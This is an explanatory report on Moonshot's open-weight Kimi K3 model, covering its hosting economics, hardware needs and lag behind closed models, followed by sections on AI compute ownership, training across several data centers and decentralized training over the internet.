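Moonshot presented K3 on July 16, 2026, and at first offered it only through its own apps and programming interface. In its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed the two strongest closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but reported that K3 consistently beat the other models tested. Outside testers broadly agreed. Artificial Analysis rated K3 about level with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Outlook Business.

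Three days after the launch, Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions. The same week, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the government was considering sanctions, and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's outputs and of getting access to restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from training on another model's outputs, China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports. Nvidia's chief executive also disagreed with the White House (Stan, *White House*, 2026). Moonshot published the weights on July 27, as planned.

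As with K3, Moonshot released the next version, K3.1 Pro, in its apps first and published the weights later, in early November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes a model of the same size with more training in coding, 3D design, financial research and long tasks for agents. A host with enough memory for K3 therefore has enough for K3.1 Pro. Huawei announced software to run K3.1 Pro on its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems, which gives Chinese hosts an alternative to American chips.

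### Who hosts K3, and at what price

On the day the weights came out, OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many hosts, listed seven providers of K3. Willison noted that most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Within days, Microsoft's customers could use K3 through Fireworks. Amazon added it to Bedrock in September under an agreement to share revenue with Moonshot, and Alibaba Cloud accepted similar terms (吕, 2026, *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*).

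Competition between companies that sell the same product usually pushes its price toward the cost of supplying it. But most of the first companies to host K3 didn't charge less than Moonshot, whose own price was not especially low. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts K3 with R1, which DeepSeek priced as a cheaper substitute for the leading models.

K3's license probably explains part of this, because hosts with more than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement with Moonshot. The technology newsletter Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low", since almost every host exceeds it. In August, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their K3 revenue, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). At 30%, a host that needs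 to keep $10 per million tokens would have to charge $14.29, which leaves little room to undercut a price of $15. A business that runs K3 only for its own staff pays Moonshot nothing.

### The machine that K3 needs

For each token, K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts and about 103 billion weights in total, but a server still has to hold the whole 1.56 TB file in fast memory. AMD (2026) fits the file on a server with eight of its MI355X chips. The weights take up about two-thirds of each chip's memory, and a single million-token conversation brings the total to 71%. AMD checked only that the model gave correct answers on this server and made no claims about its speed.

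Amazon's instructions, reprinted in HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*, call for a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, which customers must reserve in advance. Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* lists larger systems and their speeds on work like a coding agent's, where a typical request is 64,000 tokens, nine-tenths of them already in the server's cache, and a typical answer is 400 tokens.

| System | Requests at once | Output tokens per second, whole system | Output tokens per second, each user |
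|---|---|---|---|
| 32 H200 chips | 4 | 113 | 40 |
| 32 GB200 chips | 28 | 1,050 | 56 |
| 16 GB300 chips | 36 | 1,460 | 56 |

By these figures, if every request were typical and the host charged Moonshot's prices, a fully busy GB300 system would bring in roughly $330 an hour, or $21 per chip, and a fully busy H200 system about $26 an hour, or 80 cents per chip. Both would also earn something from cached text. Erdil's estimates assumed that the older H100 rents for $2 an hour per chip, so the H200 host would probably lose money. NVIDIA did less to speed up the H200 system, which lacks speculative decoding, and better software would narrow the gap between the two systems. Still, a company with a few racks of old chips can download and run K3 but may not be able to sell access to it at a profit.

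A home user is much further from being able to run K3. Holding its weights in memory would take 49 RTX 5090 graphics cards with 32 GB each, costing roughly $120,000 at 2025 prices, or 17 Macs with 96 GB each. Compressing the weights to two bits each would still leave about 700 GB and reduce accuracy somewhat.

A home computer could keep K3's experts on a solid-state drive and load them as needed, as Apple's on-device model does. AMD's figures imply that each token needs about 26 GB of expert weights. A fast consumer drive reads around 10 GB a second, so each token would take 2.6 seconds and a 1,000-token answer about 43 minutes. K3 also reasons at length before it answers, which would add to the wait. Keeping popular experts in memory would help, but K3 would still be too slow for most practical use.

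Releasing K3's weights therefore spread control of the model from one company to many organizations, but not to individuals. A bank, a university or a government department can buy a suitable server and use the model without telling Moonshot. An individual can rent one, but a cloud company will own the machine and know who is paying for it. Far more organizations could host K3 than could train it, though they are still far fewer than the people who could download it.

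### Why give the weights away?

Moonshot's compute shortage in July is the clearest reason for releasing the weights. US export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that releasing the weights lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have paid for. Chan does not think chip limits fully explain the practice, though. Open weights also let developers reach customers who would never send confidential data to a Chinese company's servers.

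According to Interconnected, Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to open the next ones. Programmers in the United States then found the open models cheap and useful, and by the time K3 appeared, the company was well known enough to make the front page of the *New York Times*.

The license lets Moonshot earn income from some of that reach. Suppose Moonshot keeps $40 of every $100 of its own sales after paying for chips, and receives $30 of every $100 that another host sells. For every $100 of spending, a customer who moves to another host then costs Moonshot $10, while a customer it could not otherwise have reached brings in $30. Releasing the weights pays if it attracts more than one new customer for every three who leave. When capacity is short, the $10 loss disappears because another customer takes the capacity that the departing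 one frees. Earlier Kimi licenses only required large users to display the model's name. Under those terms, each departing customer would have cost Moonshot $40, and new customers of other hosts would have brought it no income.

### What could end the practice

Each new generation of Moonshot's open-weight models costs more to train. Epoch AI lists the training compute of K2.5, released in January 2026, as about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. K3 uses more than three times as many weights per token, so training it on the same amount of text would take nearly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

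Open models have also earned little relative to their use. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that open models handled about 20% of the tokens in requests sent through OpenRouter. Closed models cost about six times as much on average, so they received roughly 96% of the money. OpenRouter's customers choose among models for each job and may be more willing than most people to try an open one. The data also predate K3, which is priced much closer to closed models.

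Moonshot deals with competitors reselling its work by charging a royalty, but other developers have responded by keeping their best models closed. Alibaba has offered the most advanced version of Qwen only through its own cloud. Meta, whose Llama models helped make open weights popular in 2023, released its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without publishing the weights, according to Epoch AI's data.

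A few such decisions could matter a great deal, because a small share of open models draws much of the audience. Hugging Face, the main site for downloading them, reported in 2026 that its 200 most popular models, out of some two million, accounted for about half of all downloads. Downloads are a poor measure of use, however, because one copy of K3 in a data center can serve millions of requests, while automated software may download the same tiny model repeatedly.

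Governments could also make the practice harder to sustain. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited by Interconnected, doubts that courts would clearly let the US government ban the use of freely downloaded weights, because a download might count as an exempt transfer of information. A contract with Moonshot is easier to ban because it is plainly a business transaction. The clause that helps Moonshot pay for its models therefore also exposes its American hosts more to sanctions. If the government blocked those contracts, large American hosts would have to drop K3 or break the license, although companies could probably still use it internally.

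Chip rules can affect a developer's next model before anyone has trained it. In November 2026 the United States announced a rule limiting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot then dropped a deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Tighter limits make other companies' hardware more attractive for serving a model, but they also leave a developer with less hardware for training the next one.

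### How far behind are open models?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, twelve weeks before K3's launch. If the two models are about equally capable, K3 was just under three months behind at launch. Broader estimates of the lag range from three to ten months.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), published in October, found a longer lag in cybersecurity. A study on the forum LessWrong estimated a lag of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. In December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used Artificial Analysis scores to place K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best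 closed models available to the public.

Estimates of the lag differ partly because of timing. The lag is shortest when a strong open model comes out, then grows until the next one. If a new open model appears every four months and always starts three months behind, the lag rises from three months to seven and averages five. Raschka estimated the lag a month after K3.1 Pro's weights were released, while Epoch AI averaged it over several months.

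The lag between open and closed models also depends on how it is counted. Moonshot's K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, beating the 150.0 of GPT-5, which was eight months old. But it was still behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Both gaps are longer than Epoch AI's average lag, but the uncertainty is large. The plausible range for K2.6's score, 148 to 159, includes the central estimate for GPT-5.5.

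Private tests probably give longer lags because developers cannot tune a model to questions they haven't seen. Closed developers also tune their models to public tests, so either open developers do it more or their models handle unfamiliar problems less well. Cybersecurity may lag because a company with few chips trains first for the work that most customers pay for.

Which lag matters depends on the decision. A business choosing a coding model might reasonably use the three- or four-month lag on general benchmarks. A government that wants to know how soon anyone could download a model with a dangerous ability should look at tests of that ability, preferably private ones. For cybersecurity, that means planning for about half a year.

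### Will the lag last?

Open-weight models may lag only briefly because following costs less than leading. K2.5, released almost six months after GPT-5, scores less than two points below it on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computation to train as K2.5, though it calls this figure speculative. Followers can see which methods worked, train on better chips and learn from closed models' answers. Moonshot says changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computation into capability.

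Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open models and writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, has argued that open developers are always catching up. Their models match closed ones on benchmarks within months, but closed models tend to remain more dependable in everyday work that benchmarks measure poorly. Lambert thinks open developers have a better chance with small, specialized models that do repetitive jobs cheaply. If developers pursued these, open models could become more widely used while the largest of them fell further behind closed models.

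The lag could also grow if closed developers got better at preventing others from training on their models' answers. This would hurt Moonshot considerably if Kratsios is right about K3, but much less if Moonshot is right. Closed developers can also keep a strong model for internal use, which leaves outsiders without answers to copy or a score to compare with.

Evidence from the last few years suggests that open-weight models trail the best closed models by months, and nothing about the technology requires that lag to grow to years. But keeping it short depends on a few developers being willing to pay for very large training runs and then publish the weights. Moonshot has found a way to earn money from this through hosting agreements, though the largest are only a few months old. If Moonshot and one or two others stopped releasing the weights of their best models, the lag could double within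 a year even if research did not slow down, because the newest open weights would get older.

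## Giant data centers and training across several sites

Anyone can copy Kimi K3's weights, but only an organization with a very large supply of chips can train a successor. A few companies own most of the world's AI chips, and some of them now link data centers hundreds of miles apart so that the chips can train a single model together.

### Owners and users of AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. This measure ignores differences in memory, so it is only a rough guide to what a chip can do.

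AI developers often use chips that other companies own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five leading labs had for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Lab | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
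| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These central estimates add up to 6.1 million. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. If installation takes three months, roughly 16 million were running and the five labs used 38% of them. If it takes six months, roughly 12 million were running and the labs used 51%. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which could raise the labs' share by as much as five percentage points. The remaining chips serve smaller developers, open-weight models and the recommendation systems that choose posts and ads for companies such as Meta.

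Several companies may have a stake in one data center. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) describes a Georgia site that QTS built and Microsoft leases. Microsoft owns the chips, and OpenAI probably trains models there. In Memphis, Anthropic rents chips from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor. A chip owner may therefore be able to cut off a frontier lab's computing without having any right to the lab's models.

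The leading labs' share of total compute will probably rise. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the total and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

### Who can keep paying

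Long before then, the labs would run into limits on financing. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US economic output, and was consuming most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the construction. Once the labs use nearly all the available chips, they can quadruple their compute each year only if this spending more than doubles each year. If spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would still reach $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of current US output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI itself greatly speeds up the economy.

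AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, which makes rapid expansion harder to finance. A long slump would slow construction, but it might also concentrate ownership further. Google and Microsoft can pay for chips with profits from their other businesses, while a small cloud company that borrowed to buy its chips might have to sell them. Universities or smaller developers could buy some of them cheaply, but they would still need buildings and electricity.

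### National projects

Governments have their own reasons to want large data centers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The European Union plans to build large computing centers called AI gigafactories. China's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" project encourages data centers in western China. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 large and very large data centers in 2023, a year after the project began.

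The number of data centers in a country is a poor measure of its ability to train frontier models. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then works out which chips Huawei could have installed. The result is about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis. Colossus 2 has since grown to 1.475 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, which lowers the share to 5.5%.

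Horinger also gets less computing per watt and per dollar than Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists 170 megawatts of power for the site's computing equipment and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Per H100-equivalent, both are about two and a half times the August figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). China has abundant energy, but US export controls leave it with fewer and less efficient chips.

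DeepSeek plans another cluster in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch AI's projection for a future Horinger building implies that each of these chips has about half the computing power of an H100. If so, DeepSeek's cluster would only match Horinger's current computing power.

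### Why training favors one place

Thousands of chips can divide training work in several ways, which differ mainly in how often the chips must communicate. In data parallelism, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch, the text the model learns from in one step. Each group calculates a gradient, a list of changes to the weights that would improve its predictions. The groups then combine their gradients and make the same update to every copy, so they need to communicate only once per step.

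Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer among several chips, which have to exchange results after every one or two matrix multiplications. Developers can also put different layers or experts on different chips. Large runs combine these methods. The developers of Falcon-180B, for example, used 4,096 chips to run 64 copies of the model. They divided each copy's layers among eight groups of chips, and the arithmetic in each layer among the eight chips in a group.

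Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of a 120-layer model trained with tensor parallelism, whose chips exchange results 480 times per step. If each exchange takes 9 microseconds, the delays total 4.3 milliseconds per step. If the chips were 1,000 kilometers apart, a signal would take 5 milliseconds to travel one way through optical fiber, and the delays would total 2.4 seconds. Tensor parallelism therefore has to stay among neighboring chips, but data parallelism can tolerate much longer distances.

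Moving data also limits how large a training run can be, even inside one building. As a developer adds chips, each chip does less arithmetic between data exchanges. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that in a three-month run of more than about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, moving data would take longer than the arithmetic and leave chips idle. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one-fortieth as much, according to Epoch AI. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a run would reach the limit a little over two years after Grok 4.

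A second limit, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall, comes at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Training steps have to happen in order, and adding chips can't make a step shorter than its communication delays. Suppose a model has 400 trillion weights and trains on 20 tokens per weight, in batches of 4 million tokens. It needs 2 billion steps, and with 4.3 milliseconds of delay in each, the delays alone take about 100 days.

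Larger batches would raise both limits because they reduce the number of steps and give the chips more arithmetic to do between exchanges. But beyond a certain size, the model learns little more from a larger batch than from a smaller one. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that the useful batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training text. When Epoch AI applied this finding, the first limit rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Depending on the useful batch size, that limit could therefore be a few years away or several years later than that.

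### Pressure to spread out

Electricity is the strongest reason for a company to use several sites. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* projected that the largest training run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents, far more than Colossus 2 has today. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* explains why one location may not be able to power such a run. (By "decentralized" it means training by a single company across several sites.) US grid operators took more than 55 months to process connection requests above 200 megawatts. The country's highest-capacity transmission lines carry only 6 or 7 gigawatts over long distances. Utilities may also hesitate to build for one enormous customer that could go bankrupt, while smaller loads in different regions are easier to replace.

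Some companies generate their own power, which can create legal and local problems. SpaceXAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. In April 2026, the NAACP and two environmental law groups sued, alleging that the company was running turbines without permits. Cleanview counted 59 turbines in satellite images the following month. When the NAACP asked for an emergency injunction, the company replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. TechSpot notes that residents near other data centers have objected to noise, water use and strain on the grid.

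A smaller site may face less local opposition, but a company with twenty sites has to deal with twenty communities and get many more permits, so local opposition isn't always a reason to spread out.

Land and existing buildings matter too. xAI put Colossus 1 in a closed appliance factory and filled it with 100,000 H100s in 122 days, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Linking sites also lets a company keep using older data centers that are too small to train a frontier model on their own. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* reports that Microsoft's new network includes earlier generations of its AI supercomputers.

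### Ten gigawatts across 23 sites

Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run in the eastern United States to test how far one company could scale training across several sites. It chose 23 gas power plants, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a data center near each. Together the sites would have about 3.7 million Nvidia chips. Running at 30% of their peak speed for around 100 days, the chips could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as the Grok 4 run.

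The model would have 72 trillion weights, use 4 trillion of them for each token, and train on 2,000 trillion tokens. Each site would hold a full copy of the model and process part of every batch. Epoch AI assumed batches of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run would need about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds.

After each batch, the sites would exchange gradients around a ring of dedicated fiber 4,800 kilometers long. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel around it. Sending the gradients takes roughly another 200 milliseconds if each link carries 6 petabits a second, thirty times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. If the chips sit idle during the exchanges, training takes almost five days longer, an increase of nearly 5%. The sites could reduce this delay by sending some gradients while they compute others.

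The network would cost $410 million, with about $290 million going to the fiber and its installation and $120 million to switches. This would add less than 0.2% to the cost of the data centers, which would take about $90 billion to build and another $150 billion to fill with server racks.

The weakest assumption is the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from research by Bergsma and colleagues. The largest batch in DeepSeek-V3's training had 63 million tokens, about one-seventeenth of the assumed size. If 63 million were still the largest useful size, the model would need an update every 0.27 seconds, and a 220-millisecond exchange between sites could lengthen the run by 80%. More bandwidth would help, but the distance would still add 24 milliseconds to each update. A run on one campus would also have trouble with such frequent updates, though it would avoid most of that delay.

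Training across an ocean is harder than training across state borders. A cable with MAREA's capacity would need almost six seconds to carry the gradients for each update, longer than the chips would spend processing the whole batch. A synchronized run of this kind could cover a large part of a continent, but adding sites across the Atlantic would require many more cables or a method that exchanges much less data.

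Epoch AI concludes that power shortages at single locations are unlikely to slow AI much, but it still expects companies to prefer large campuses where they can get them. Separate sites add points of failure and complicate the software, and laying fiber across several states requires permits. A campus can also run any future training method, including one that needs more communication. In line with this, Baxtel's *xAI* reports that SpaceX confirmed in November 2026 that it was planning a campus in Arizona that would draw up to 6 gigawatts. For runs above 10 gigawatts, though, Epoch AI expects companies to link several sites.

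### What companies have built

*Gemini* (2023) reports that Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers, using groups of its own chips, called TPUs. Google split the model across the chips within each group and used data parallelism between groups. Its network was fast enough to keep every copy of the model synchronized. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a later model trained on several groups of 8,960 chips, again across data centers. Epoch AI says the groups were in nearby buildings, so the run doesn't show that the method works over hundreds of miles.

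Nvidia tested a much longer distance in 2025, when it trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Later that year, Microsoft opened its Atlanta site and connected it to one in Wisconsin, about 700 miles away. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the company has laid or repurposed 120,000 miles of fiber for the network, and gives land and power as the reasons for the distance between the sites. In the article, Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, says that future training will need several regions and that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". The article describes what the network should be able to do, but doesn't name any frontier model that Microsoft or OpenAI trained across the two sites.

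Companies are also trying to reduce how much data sites exchange. In April 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presented a Google method that lets groups of chips train without staying closely synchronized. Google used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over connections of just 2 to 5 gigabits a second, according to NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training*. Related methods let independent owners train a model together over the internet.

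### Reinforcement learning is easier to spread

The limits on distance discussed so far apply to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Most of the computation can go into generating attempts, which is inference. Different sites can generate attempts independently because one attempt doesn't depend on another.

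A site that generates attempts needs a recent copy of the weights but does not need to exchange gradients every few seconds. Sending a 1.56-terabyte copy of Kimi K3 over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 21 minutes. The results are much smaller. A server rack that writes 400,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, produces only about 13 megabits a second, which many home internet connections could carry.

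In reinforcement learning, updating the model's weights still requires closely linked chips, and the model's attempts become less useful if they come from weights that are too old. But if nine-tenths of the computation goes into generating attempts, only the remaining tenth has to run on those chips. A company could generate attempts on servers that normally serve customers, when demand is low. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a real 10-gigawatt run to go to reinforcement learning and generating training data, but it analyzed pure pretraining because that is the hardest case.

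### One company in control

In Epoch AI's hypothetical run, an average site has about 4% of the chips. If a local authority shut one down, the company could redistribute the work and continue a little more slowly. Google's software did something similar when machines failed during the Gemini 2.5 run, continuing training at about 97% of normal speed while the failed part recovered. But the company directing the run can stop all 23 sites at once and decides who gets the finished weights. A government with authority over that company could order it to stop without visiting any of the data centers.

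## Training a model over the internet

A company can lay fiber between its own data centers, but independent owners who pool their machines usually have to rely on the public internet, where a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. At that speed, ordinary methods would take about 5,000 years to train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

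DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. In batches of 63 million tokens, that takes about 235,000 updates. For each update, a site has to send its gradients and receive the combined result, at 32 bits per weight each way:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits a second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or 8.3 days

Multiplying by 235,000 gives a little over 5,300 years. To finish the exchanges in 100 days, the sites would have to send about 20,000 times less data.

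### Train alone, then average

The biggest single saving comes from DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers published in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and saves a copy of them.
2. Each site trains on its own share of the text for, say, 500 steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site compares its new weights with the saved copy to find how much its training changed each one.
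4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. Each site applies the average to its saved copy, with some momentum carried over from earlier rounds. All sites now hold the same weights again and can start the next round.

The sites communicate once instead of 500 times, which would cut 5,300 years to about 11.

Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) tested the method at Prime Intellect in *OpenDiLoCo*. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model with 150 million weights reached 13.73 with DiLoCo across eight sites and 13.68 with ordinary training that used the same total computation. But DiLoCo did clearly worse when they stopped halfway, because it learns more slowly at first. A model with 1.1 billion weights was more sensitive to long gaps between exchanges. It reached 10.76 when four sites averaged every 125 steps and 11.14 when they averaged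 every 500. Ordinary training reached 10.52.

They also trained the larger model across Canada, Finland and two US states, over connections of 127 to 935 megabits a second. The sites trained separately for about 67 minutes at a time, then took five minutes to average their changes to the model.

### Sending less

Sites can also compress what they send by rounding each number to 8 or 4 bits, or by sending only the largest changes. To avoid losing the rest, each site stores what it left out and adds it to a later update.

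*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined these techniques to train a model with 72 billion weights. Each site sent only the 64 largest changes from each block of 4,096, using 12 bits for each change's position and 2 bits for its value. This took 896 bits per block instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The sites also trained for 30 steps between exchanges. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, the two savings together would reduce 5,300 years to about 15 months.

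This assumes that each site receives one combined update per round. In the Covenant run, every site downloaded the others' updates separately, so each site's download grew with the number of sites. Each update was about 2 gigabytes, so with 20 sites, each had to download about 37 gigabytes per round. At the 500 megabits a second that Lidin and colleagues give as the limit, this would take ten minutes, yet they report only 70 seconds of communication per round. A speed of 500 mega*bytes* a second fits that time much better. If that was the real speed, the participants had connections that are common in data centers but rare in homes.

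Another technique, streaming, hides the delay. The sites exchange one part of the model at a time and keep training while the data travels.

Epoch AI estimates how much such methods could scale up Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 run, which used DiLoCo and exchanged 8-bit numbers every 100 steps. Using 4-bit numbers and sending only a quarter of them would cut the data eightfold, which would allow a model eight times as large. Larger models also need more text, so the training run could use 64 times as much computation. Streaming could quadruple that to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the rough estimate for Kimi K3. Nobody has combined all these methods at that scale, and each reduces accuracy somewhat, but Epoch AI doubts that bandwidth will be the main limit.

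### Splitting the model between machines

With DiLoCo, every site must hold the whole model. Covenant therefore required each participant to have at least eight B200 chips, which rules out nearly every home.

The company Pluralis Research divides the model's layers among machines instead. One machine runs the first few layers and sends its intermediate results to a machine with the next few. During training, corrections then travel back the same way. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis trained an 8.6-billion-weight model this way. A 4,096-token text produces 5,120 numbers per token at each boundary between machines, or 671 megabits in all. Sending that takes more than three seconds at 200 megabits a second. Pluralis designed the model so that about 51 numbers per token are enough to reconstruct the full set, which reduces the delay to a few hundredths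 of a second plus the travel time.

This approach gets easier as models grow. A model twice as wide sends twice as much data between machines but does four times as much arithmetic in each layer, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) goes further by removing the need to send corrections between blocks of layers. Each block learns its own task of recovering the right text from a version with a certain amount of noise. The blocks then work in sequence to turn pure noise into text. On one graphics chip, a small model reached an error of 1.36, close to the 1.32 from ordinary training. A shorter run with three machines connected over the internet reached 1.81. The results are encouraging for a new method, but the models are far too small to show whether it would work for anything like a frontier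 model.

### Reinforcement learning with old weights

Reinforcement learning is easier than pretraining to spread across machines, whether over the internet or between one company's data centers. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the machines that generate attempts at tasks use weights that are often two to five updates old, so they can keep working while newer weights download.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 is the largest such run that Epoch AI found. More than 800 machines generated attempts at tasks, which were used to improve QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-weight model. The training machines discarded groups of attempts that had all scored the same, because these didn't show what to change. As a result, generating attempts used four times as much computation as updating the weights. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* reports that generation takes more than 90% of running time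 in many cases, and describes a setup in which separate Macs generate the attempts while a data center chip updates the model.

INTELLECT-2 began with a model that Alibaba had pretrained and released. Groups that use this method can improve a strong open-weight model, but they still need someone to supply one.

### The cost of many copies

DiLoCo becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows, because each site moves toward a slightly different model during a round and some of that work cancels out. Epoch AI cites research by Charles and colleagues in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training computation by a factor of 1.5, or about a third.

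If each further eightfold increase in the number of sites multiplies the computation needed by another 1.5, 64 sites need 2.25 times as much as one site, and 10,000 sites need about six times as much. This is a long extrapolation. Covenant capped its run at 20 sites, where the same rule gives a factor of 1.8.

Under this rule, the extra computation depends on the number of copies of the model, not the number of machines. If 10,000 machines worked in groups of 100, with one copy per group, they would need only about 2.5 times as much computation. Splitting the model across machines could therefore reduce the extra computation and allow smaller machines to be used, though it would also add delays.

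### What the runs produced

The table compares the main pretraining runs with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centers in 2023. Where the developers gave no figure for computation, the table uses six operations per weight per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Year | Weights | Tokens | Computation (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
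| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B, first run | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | Not reported |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

The scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested all the models except Pluralis-8B in the same way. Nous Research's Consilience did no better than guessing on this exam but did better on simpler tests. INTELLECT-1's low score is partly due to its small budget. On Epoch AI's broader index, it was about as capable as a Qwen model that used a similar amount of computation.

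Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that training over the internet need not make a model worse. It roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B with a little over half the computation, scoring higher on MMLU and lower on some tests of common sense. The comparison isn't controlled, since Covenant could use better training text than Meta had in 2023. LLaMA-2-70B is also a very old standard. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) calls Covenant-72B a model that people would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024 but "a bit old fashioned in 2026". The chat version of Covenant-72B scored 40.9% on MMLU-Pro, well below the 52% of Tencent's much smaller Hunyuan-4B, although the test conditions may differ.

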